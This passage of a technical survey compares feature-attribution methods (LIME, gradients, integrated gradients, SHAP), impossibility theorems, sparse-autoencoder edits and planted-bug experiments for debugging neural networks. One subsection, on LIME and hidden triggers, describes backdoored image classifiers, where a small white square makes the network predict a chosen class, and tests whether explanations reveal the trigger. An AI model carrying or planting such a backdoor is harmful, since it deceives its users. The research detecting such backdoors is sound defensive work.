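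The example is easy for LIME because one patch contains the whole cue. Garreau and Mardaoui also analyse a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape is spread over p patches and hidden patches turn black, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). They confirmed this on a handwritten digit. With five patches, each coefficient is about 1/16 and the total is about 5/16, although hiding any one patch changes the output from 1 to 0. LIME therefore understates cues that need several patches at once, because its random copies rarely show all of them together.

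### Correlated features

If the detector has a second snow feature that always equals the first, the lasso can split the total weight of 2 between them in any way, while the elastic net gives each a weight of about 1.

Real features are seldom identical, and Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove a limit on how far the elastic net's weights can differ when features are merely correlated. In least-squares regression, if two features have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the difference between their weights is at most proportional to

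√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where λ₂ is the strength of the squared penalty. The square root is 1 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.2 at 0.98 and 0 at 1. When λ₂ is small the bound is loose, and the elastic net behaves much like the lasso.

Equal weights keep both snow features on the list but make each look less important. With two copies, each has the same weight as the muzzle feature. With ten copies, each has a weight of 0.2, and someone who looked only at the heaviest feature would conclude that the detector relies mainly on muzzles. To avoid this mistake, someone has to recognise which features respond to the same thing and add their weights together.

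Two networks can give the same score to every possible image even if one has a single snow feature in its decision layer and the other has ten. The gradient, integrated gradients and LIME are the same for both networks, because they depend only on the function from pixels to score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and regard it as a requirement for attribution methods. The weights of a decision layer lack this property. They can show how a network is built, which a saliency map cannot, but they can also look quite different for two networks that behave identically.

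Correlation also limits what anyone can conclude from rankings of features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider models that someone has trained repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds. They would like a ranking of the features to be

- faithful, so that it puts feature A above feature B whenever A has the higher importance score in the model;
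- stable, so that it is the same for every retrained model;
- complete, so that it puts one of every two features above the other.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated features A and B, one trained model scores A higher and another scores B higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A first for the second model too, which is unfaithful because that model scores B higher. The proof is four lines long, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof language Lean.

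Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between features that play the same role. The elastic net also produces ties between identical features, without retraining.

This theorem matters a great deal to someone who wants to say which cue models learn from the training data. It matters less to an engineer with a single faulty network, who needs a ranking that is faithful to that network but does not need it to be stable. The theorem assumes that feature A is the same thing in every model. That is true when someone refits a decision layer on frozen features, but not when they retrain the whole network, because feature 17 of one network has no particular relation to feature 17 of the next.

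### Explanations as local approximations

In the picture with bright snow, the gradient gives the background 0 and LIME gives it 2, and neither has made an error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain such disagreements by showing that eight popular methods solve the same kind of problem. Each method looks for a simple model g that minimises

E_ξ [ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

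Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random disturbance of it, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from the network f on the disturbed input. For all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the explanation. The methods differ in which disturbances they use and whether g must match the network's output or its gradient.

| Method | Disturbed inputs | What g has to match | Explanation if f is linear with weights w |
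|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradient | w |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | gradient | w |
| Integrated gradients | x₀ faded towards black by a random factor | gradient | w × x₀ |
| LIME | x₀ with random parts switched off | output | w × x₀ |

The other four are occlusion (which switches off one part of the input at a time), gradient × input, KernelSHAP, and a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights coarse regions of an image, do not fit the scheme.

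Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the network on one set of perturbed inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the network and the nearest linear model. To prove this, they find an input where the explanation fails and build a new set that contains it. In the wolf example, the gradient at a = 0.8 correctly predicts that the score stays the same for any whiteness above 0.53, but at a = 0 the prediction is off by 2 points. LIME's coefficient is exact when the background is either present or black, but a straight line between those two cases underestimates the score at a = 0.53 by 0.67. We can therefore judge which explanation is best only after specifying which changes to the picture matter.

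Methods that only switch parts of the input on and off also miss responses to values in between. If the network's response oscillates with a patch's shade and is the same for the original patch as for a black one, LIME shows no effect, however strongly the network responds to intermediate shades.

Han and colleagues propose a minimal test for choosing between methods, which is that the explanation of a linear network should recover the network's weights. On continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass, but LIME and integrated gradients fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input value. They therefore measure how much a pixel contributed to this particular score rather than how strongly the model depends on it. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version of LIME for tabular data and found that its coefficients are proportional to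 the gradient when the function being explained is linear. They also found that poor settings can make LIME miss important features even in this linear case.

Han and colleagues confirmed the theory in 2022 on small models that predict life expectancy or loan repayment. They then ranked the methods with a common test, which alters the features rated unimportant and checks that the prediction hardly changes. LIME and integrated gradients did best when they set those features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise. This kind of test favours methods that disturb the input in the same way as the test.

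A decision layer is a linear function of the learned features, so applying the methods to the features h instead of the pixels removes most of this disagreement. The gradient of the class score with respect to hₖ is W_ck. LIME and integrated gradients with a reference value of zero both give W_ck hₖ(x), the term that feature k adds to the score of this image. The only remaining choice is whether to report the weight or the contribution. The function from pixels to features is still nonlinear, so the disagreements return when someone tries to find out what feature k responds to.

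### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can show if a small change to an input feature, such as a pixel, would change the network's output. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark in X-ray images would ask this about the watermark's pixels.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and a property they call linearity. Completeness means the same as it does for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may be an average over several inputs. Linearity means that in a model without interactions between features, each feature gets the same attribution as it would on its own. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of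 the other features. The theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient.

The question becomes a hypothesis test. The engineer sees only the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output ignores the watermark" and "the output depends on it". The specificity of the test is the probability of a correct decision in the first case, and the sensitivity is the probability of a correct decision in the second, each for the least favourable network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

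specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some network has both. In the wolf detector, completeness forces the attribution of the background to equal its effect at a = 0.8 minus its effect at a = 0. An attribution of 2 fits the clipped snow feature, which is flat around a = 0.8, but it also fits a contribution of 2.5a, where the score drops as soon as the background darkens. An attribution of 0 fits a network that ignores the background, but it also fits one in which the background contributes 5|a − 0.4|, which equals 2 at both a = 0 and a = 0.8 and changes steeply around a = 0.8. The engineer needs the slope at a = 0.8, which the attribution doesn't determine because it depends only on the effects at those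 two points.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the engineer asks about, as a black-image baseline normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible networks contains functions that behave in a chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

A worst case over all networks may not represent the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. For a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong for between 25% and 50% of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the attributions against direct measurements. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did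 much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

The image result is weaker evidence against LIME than it looks, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as features and ran LIME with Gaussian noise, whereas the usual image version hides whole patches. They also tested only small networks, trained on images of digits and clothing and on CIFAR-10.

The theorem leaves several ways out. One is to use a linear model, since all these methods identify its behaviour correctly. Another is to ask only about extremely small changes, which the gradient can answer perfectly. A third is to skip the attribution and query the network directly. Suppose that the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and that the engineer wants to detect a change of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries there are no false alarms, and the sensitivity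 is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and testing ten pixels that vary together takes about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. A watermark takes fewer queries to test if the engineer already suspects it and can remove it as a whole.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result to the plain gradient. It starts from the set of functions that the network might be, given what the user already knows. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of this set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. If the user knows that the function is linear, its value and gradient at one point determine it. If the user knows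 only that the function is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, because the slope at one point doesn't constrain the function elsewhere. The gradient is also uninformative if the function may be linear with tiny, steep wiggles.

This is compatible with the perfect score that Bilodeau and colleagues give the gradient for extremely small changes. The gradient is correct at one point, but without further knowledge the user can't infer anything from it about the next point. Ordinary image networks may well resemble the wiggly case, since Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives change sharply between images that look identical.

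Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes informative again if the user knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small. Another remedy is to certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their framework is for tabular data, but they note that networks trained to resist adversarial images often have interpretable gradients. Wong and colleagues used a network trained this way for their main feature visualisations, because the features of standard networks were often hard to interpret.

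Attribution can fail even on simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility proof for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs and a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. People can also deliberately build models that behave badly but still get harmless-looking explanations from LIME.

The sparse layer only partly avoids these theorems. The score is a linear function of the learned features, so we can tell exactly whether it depends on feature k. But feature k is itself a complicated function of the pixels, so an attribution method used to test whether it depends on snow has the same limits.

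### From probe coefficients to the effects of edits

A sparse autoencoder raises a similar problem inside the network. Researchers usually pick out the latents behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, then suppress or amplify those latents and expect the behaviour to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a latent's activity during a behaviour does not generally justify this expectation.

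Let H be the activations of a language model at some layer and F(H) an output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An edit changes H to H + Δ(H). To first order, its average effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute. The alternative is to fit a linear probe that predicts the output from a latent's activity, and to multiply its coefficient by the size of the average edit. Guo and colleagues call the result ρ, the change that the probe implies.

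Observations alone cannot determine α, because natural prompts move the activations only in certain directions and an edit may move them in another. If we add to F a function that is zero for every activation that natural prompts produce but slopes steeply in the direction of the edit, every correlation and probe coefficient stays the same, while the effect of the edit can take any value, positive or negative. With the duplicated snow feature, for example, scores of 2h₁, 2h₂ and h₁ + h₂ agree on every photograph, but setting h₁ to zero in a snowy picture lowers them by 2, 0 and 1 respectively.

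When gradients are available, Guo and colleagues split the error of the probe exactly:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual measures the difference between the regression slope across many prompts and the average local slope. It arises when the output is a curved function of the activations. Suppose half of the wolf detector's photographs have whiteness a = 0 and the other half have a = 0.8. A regression of the score on whiteness has a slope of 2/0.8 = 2.5, but the local slope is 0 in every photograph.

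The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's input differs from what the edit changes. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two activations are always equal, but the output uses only the second. A probe on the first has a coefficient of 1, although editing the first does not change the output. The same thing happens in a language model when the probe takes only the last word as input and the latent is active earlier in the prompt.

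The covariance matters for ablation because setting a latent to zero changes it by an amount that varies across prompts. Suppose a latent is 1 in one prompt out of ten and 0 in the other nine, and the slope of the output with respect to it is 5 in that one prompt and 0 in the others. The average edit is −0.1 and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying them gives an estimated effect of −0.05. The true average effect is −0.5, because the latent is active only in the prompt where the output is sensitive to it.

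Guo and colleagues measured the gap on four language models with publicly available sparse autoencoders, using tasks such as recalling capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. They first used a statistical importance test to pick out latents that seemed relevant to each task. The table compares the two predictions for these latents. The last two columns show how often each method predicted the right sign, as a percentage of the ablations that had a nonzero effect.

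| Model | Pairs of latent and task | Median size of gradient effect as a share of probe coefficient (%) | Right sign, gradient (%) | Right sign, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2 | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8 | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2 | 97 | 35 |

The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the latents had a real effect but a predicted effect near zero. Almost all of these latents were never active at the last position, the only one the probe read. Probes that averaged over all positions missed far fewer of these effects but still overstated them in aggregate.

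The difference also changes which latents a researcher would choose. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the importance test ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but their general comparison also favored choosing latents by gradient. In every combination of model and task, latent sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient. The gradient also did better than the importance test on three of the four models.

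Gradients predicted the effects of small edits almost perfectly, and they usually got the sign right for edits as large as a latent's highest observed activation. But at five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem that activations can encode a distinction the network does not use. It proves that a ReLU network can use a distinction only if its activations separate the two cases linearly at some layer, but that this separation is not sufficient, because a later layer may erase it. The paper therefore looks for features in the gradients of a part of the network, summed over its outputs, instead of in its activations. In a test with artificially coloured pictures of clothing, the method made it less likely that a colour the network only encoded would be mistaken for one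 it used.

### Why a final linear layer escapes

The weights of a decision layer give the effect of editing a feature directly, without this inference. Adding t to feature k while holding the other features fixed changes the score for class c by exactly W_ck t, for every image and any t. Setting the feature to zero changes the score by −W_ck hₖ(x).

Guo and colleagues' three terms explain why. The score is a linear function of the features, so the regression slope equals the local slope and the Stein residual is zero. The slope is the same for every image, so it cannot vary with the edit. The layer contains every feature that the score depends on, so no variable is omitted.

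This exactness holds only for the model that uses the sparse layer. For the original dense network, the same weights are only probe coefficients, because they come from a regression on observed images. Suppose the dense layer assigns weights (0, 2) to two identical snow features and a lasso assigns them (2, 0). Deleting the first feature then lowers the sparse model's score on a snowy image by 2 points but doesn't change the dense network's score.

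Painting over the snow in a photograph may change dozens of features at once, and the sum of those changes determines the new score. Setting a single feature to zero can produce a combination of features that no photograph would cause. The feature's weight still gives the correct change in score for that combination, but the result may have little bearing on how the network handles real photographs.

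The exactness extends to the latents of a sparse autoencoder if they describe the activations that enter the decision layer directly. Changing latent j by t then changes the score by t(W_c·dⱼ), as long as the autoencoder's reconstruction error stays fixed. For latents in earlier layers, nonlinear steps lie between the edit and the score, so an engineer can use the gradient to estimate the effect of a small edit but must run the edited network to measure the effect of a large one.

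## Experiments with deliberately planted bugs

Researchers plant bugs to have a correct explanation to compare a saliency map with, because nobody knows for certain which cues a network trained on ordinary data uses. They add a cue, such as a coloured square in a corner, to the training images of one class and train the network. Once they have confirmed that the network uses the cue, they test whether an explanation reveals this.

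If the network can classify pictures that contain only the planted cue, the cue is enough for a decision, but the network may still use the object when there is one. A stricter way to confirm the bug is to scramble the cue so that it no longer matches the label. If accuracy then falls to chance, the network learned almost nothing else of use.

Researchers can only plant bugs they have thought of. They mostly choose visible cues with a definite location, because they can mark that location on the image and use it as the correct answer. They also know which images contain the cue and which class it is associated with. An engineer debugging an unfamiliar network knows none of this. Success on a planted bug therefore shows that a method can confirm a suspected bug, but it is weak evidence that the method can find one nobody suspected.

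### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, on bugs from all three of their categories. To plant a spurious correlation, they pasted every bird onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed the network backgrounds with no animal in them, it classified 97% by the planted correlation, labeling sky as bird and bamboo as dog.

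They used the structural similarity index to compare each map with a mask that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The index compares two images region by region for brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical images. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Maps of random noise scored about 0.000003.

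A second, weighted mask is the plain mask multiplied by the map that the same method produces for the background alone. The table gives results for eight of the methods.

| Method | Similarity to plain mask | Similarity to weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
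| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Explanations from most methods, including LIME, resemble the plain mask moderately and the weighted mask closely, so they highlight the background. But the weighted mask comes partly from the method being tested, so a high score may only mean that the method highlights a background the same way with and without an animal in front of it. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, has the best score on the weighted mask and almost the worst on the plain one.

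The plain mask is also questionable because it spreads importance evenly over the background and gives none to the animal, although the network might rely on a few stalks of bamboo and part of the dog. The test with empty backgrounds does not rule out that possibility.

The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared maps of the same image from a network that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. A likely reason is that a network has to use the pixels showing a bird whether it is trained to label the image "bird" or "dog", so a map of where the evidence is looks similar in both cases.

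To imitate a coding error, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of VGG-16, an ImageNet network, with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised, consistent with randomisation tests from 2018. The team cites a proof that passing mainly positive signals back through many layers amounts to multiplying by a matrix that approaches rank one. Such a matrix turns any starting signal into the same pattern, up to scale. The map therefore hardly depends on the upper layers, and an engineer would see nothing unusual in it if the decision layer were damaged.

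To create a test-time bug, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained for other tasks, then compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The table gives the maps' visual similarity and their rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance.

| Method | Digit network: similarity | Digit network: rank correlation | ImageNet network: similarity | ImageNet network: rank correlation |
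|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient maps look moderately alike even though their pixel rankings are unrelated. The garment's outline, which is the same in both maps, probably accounts for much of the resemblance. Someone judging by eye could easily accept a map from a network trained only to recognize digits.

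### Unknown cues and false alarms

The background experiment used images that contained the cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also considered an engineer who does not know a cue exists. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the images of one class.

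They measured a network's dependence on a cue with a spurious score:

spurious score = P(f predicts c for x⁺, given that f does not predict c for x)

Here x is an image without the cue, x⁺ is the same image with the cue added, and c is the class that had the cue in training. A score of 0.9 means adding the cue moves 90% of the images from other classes into c. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

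Let E_s and E_n be the maps from a spurious and a normal network, m the mask that marks the cue, and S the structural similarity. Their measures are:

- **known cue:** S(E_s(x⁺), m), which should be high, because the map of a tagged image should highlight the tag;
- **unknown cue:** S(E_s(x), E_n(x)), which should be low, because otherwise the spurious network looks normal on images without the cue;
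- **false alarm:** S(E_n(x⁺), E_s(x⁺)), which should be low, because only one of the networks uses the cue;
- **false alarm against the mask:** S(E_n(x⁺), m), which should be low, because the normal network ignores the cue.

The most useful comparison for an engineer who suspects the tag is between the known-cue score and the false alarm against the mask. Both measure how closely a map matches the tag, and they differ only in which network the map explains.

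| Method | Hand, tag used | Hand, tag ignored | Knee, tag used | Knee, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

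Saliency maps highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it, so an engineer who sees it highlighted cannot conclude that the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matches the tag slightly better for the network that ignores it than for the one that uses it. Guided backpropagation is best at finding a tag in use, but it also gives the strongest false alarms. The tag's sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to make it stand out in a map.

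The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret. For the tag, guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75, so its maps of untagged images look much the same for both kinds of network. The other methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods fail to reveal an unknown cue, but by their definition a low score means that the maps differ. They give no comparison between two normal networks, whose maps might differ just as much. A simpler and better argument for their conclusion is that an engineer usually has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

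All four methods failed on the blurred background, even when given images that contained it. The known-cue scores were 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays and at most 0.35 on the other tasks. The size of this failure is uncertain, because the appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, without showing whether the network responded to the blur, the brightness or something else there.

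TCAV, which tests concepts that the user supplies as example images, gave fewer false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared the distributions of its scores with a significance test. When the user supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the test identified networks that relied on that cue and did not flag normal networks. Even a conspicuous tag should have little effect on TCAV if the class score does not respond to it. But TCAV did not detect the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the test showed no significant difference between spurious and normal networks.

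The program ACE tries to find concepts without the user's help by cutting images into segments and treating each group of similar segments as a concept. In the tests, segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur. LIME, which was not tested, also depends on segmentation, so it may have the same problem.

They also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the loss on a test image. When the test image had a tag, a spurious network's most influential training images included more tagged ones, but again someone had to choose a tagged test image first. The spurious networks even scored better on a standard check that counts how many of the most influential images share the test image's class.

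### LIME and hidden triggers

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested LIME and nine other methods on backdoors. A backdoor is a planted bug that makes a network predict a chosen class whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The paper's trigger was a white square in the lower right corner, added to 5% of the training data.

Researchers checked whether the explanation changes along with the network's behaviour, rather than comparing one map with one mask. In one test, they saved copies of the network while it was learning the backdoor. For each copy, they recorded the probability of the target class and the share of the trigger that fell within the top 10% of pixels in the explanation. Each explanation method's score is the Pearson correlation between these two series. In another test, they kept the network fixed and gradually revealed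 the trigger, from 10% to 100%.

In one example of the training test, the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.98 and LIME had 0.61. In one example of the gradual reveal, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.95 and the plain gradient had −0.88. The plain gradient's map therefore covered less of the trigger as the network grew more confident. Saturation, which integrated gradients were designed to fix, would explain this.

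Integrated gradients and a smoothed version of them were consistently among the best methods for images when results were averaged over these tests and one without a backdoor. LIME and KernelSHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. But both were among the best in the gradual reveal with different triggers on CIFAR-10, so these results do not support a fixed ranking. A correlation also ignores the overall level, so a method whose coverage of the trigger rises from 5% to 10% can score as well as one whose coverage rises from 0% to 100%.

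### Cues that are missing from the image

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) planted a bug by adding a red square to training photographs of sheep, but not to those of cows. They then fine-tuned a network to tell the two apart, and it mistook many sheep without the square for cows. As with the wolf on grass, a map of the test image cannot explain these mistakes, because they happened when a cue was missing.

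For one of these sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal itself. That gives the engineer no hint of the problem. Bacha and George therefore made maps of the training images instead. Let L be the loss and θ the network's weights. They score the influence of a training image on a test image by

S = cos(∇_θ L(training image), ∇_θ L(test image))

This cosine is close to 1 when the weight changes that would reduce the loss on one image would also reduce it on the other. The gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image then shows which parts of that image are responsible for its influence. The most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the gradient map highlighted the square.

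The sheep map is a single example, but two other checks support the method. When Bacha and George added the square to a larger share of the training images of sheep, the network recognised fewer ordinary sheep and the maps put more weight on the square. In a test on CIFAR-10, they kept only the highest-rated 20% of pixels in an influential image and trained on the result for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of pixels.

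The method needs the original training data, and someone still has to recognise the highlighted region as a flaw. But the engineer can start from a mistake, without knowing the cue or having a test image that contains it.

### Clustering many maps

An engineer who does not know which images contain a cue could make a saliency map for every image and group the maps. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) does this by linking similar maps in a graph and looking for clusters. Each cluster should correspond to a different strategy the network uses, so images where it relies on a watermark should end up together.

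Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on datasets with very few exceptions to the planted rule. In the symmetric version, each class had 490 images that followed the rule and 10 that broke it. In the asymmetric version, only one class had such a rare group. Ordinary validation did not reveal when a network had learned the planted rule. On a synthetic task, a network that should have judged the brightness of a small square learned the brightness of the background instead. It had 97.5% accuracy on the validation images, which followed the same rule, and 51.1% on a balanced test set.

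The table shows how well SpRAy recovered the rare groups. A precision of 20% means a fifth of the images SpRAy assigned to a group belonged there.

| Task | Cue | Images assigned to rare groups | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square, symmetric | brightness of the background | 10 and 11 | 100 and 82 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20 and 58 |
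| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | colour cast of a hospital's images | 11 | 82 |
| Blond hair, both versions | gender | no usable groups | – |

These results make the method look better than it is, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. Delzer and Bender drew most of the cluster boundaries by hand, after trying many settings and several layers of the network. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

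Scoring a method only on the planted bug counts any other real bug it finds as an error, so some of the failures may have been discoveries of other bugs. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared in only one class. In the hair task, it often grouped them by background colour, which Delzer and Bender suspect was correlated with the label by chance. They had no labels for these cues and did not pursue them.

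Delzer and Bender also tested a repair that gives evidence about where a planted bug is located. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the learned features and retrains only the decision layer on a balanced set of images. It works if the features already include the genuine cue and the old layer gives too much weight to the spurious one. With correct group labels, it raised average accuracy across the groups from 72.5% to 82.7% on a set of ovarian follicle images, but only from 51.1% to 52.1% on the symmetric brightness task. The final features in that task may have lacked the genuine cue, or there may have been too little data, since the balanced set contained just 32 images and the network already classified all of them correctly.

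### Planted bugs and learned features

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, applied both saliency maps and a method based on internal activations to the same planted bug. They put a red patch on most photographs of cats and a blue patch on most photographs of dogs. Their network was 96.5% accurate on test images with the same pattern but only 54% accurate when they randomised the patch colours, so it had learned little about how to tell cats from dogs.

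The method records the activations at four layers and sorts them into two or three clusters per layer. Each image then has a path, such as 0→1→1→1, that lists its cluster at each layer. Nearly all of the 10,000 images followed one of three paths.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
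| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The paths follow the colour of the patch more closely than the animal. Cats with a blue patch took the same path as the dogs.

Four gradient-based methods pointed to the same bug. In the example images, they put almost all of the importance inside the patch when it was red or blue, but scattered it when the patch was green or cyan. A single map of an image with a red or blue patch shows that the patch matters. The viewer has to compare several maps to see that the colour matters too, whereas a page of images from one path makes the colour obvious.

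The comparison is informal because Kroeger and Bindschaedler judged the maps from a few examples. Cluster paths describe which images the network represents in similar ways but, unlike a sparse linear model, don't show how much each feature adds to the score.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, went further and used learned features to repair a classifier. They trained it on the internal activations of a small language model to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so nothing in the labels distinguished profession from gender. Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

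1. It uses gradients to estimate which sparse autoencoder latents have the largest effects on the classifier's output.
2. A person reads passages that activate each of these latents and judges whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. SHIFT sets the irrelevant latents, such as those that respond to female pronouns, to zero.
4. Optionally, it retrains the classifier with those latents still switched off.

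On balanced biographies, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% with retraining, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The person only had to recognise an irrelevant latent in the list. They needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors, and they did not have to name gender in advance, as TCAV would require. Recognising an irrelevant latent is easier for pronouns than for a cue that looks relevant, such as a hospital's way of staining tissue.

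*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of this experiment. It scores an autoencoder by the share of the lost accuracy that it recovers:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

A_biased is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_ablated is its accuracy after the chosen latents are removed, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. With the SHIFT figures from before retraining, the score would be (88 − 62)/(93 − 62), or about 0.84.

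SAEBench avoids human judgement by choosing the latents that contribute most to a probe for the spurious cue. This requires knowing the cue in advance, whereas the person in SHIFT only has to recognise it. A high score means that a few latents capture the cue well enough for someone to remove it without destroying the rest of the classifier, but not that an engineer reading those latents would have noticed the problem.

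### Comparing the two approaches

None of these experiments tests both an attribution method and a sparse decision layer on the same planted bug, and their scores are not comparable. The similarity between a map and a mask measures whether the map highlights the right place, while the accuracy after SHIFT measures whether removing a set of latents fixes the classifier. A map could highlight the right place without suggesting a repair. Removing latents could also fix a classifier even if nobody could say exactly what each one meant.

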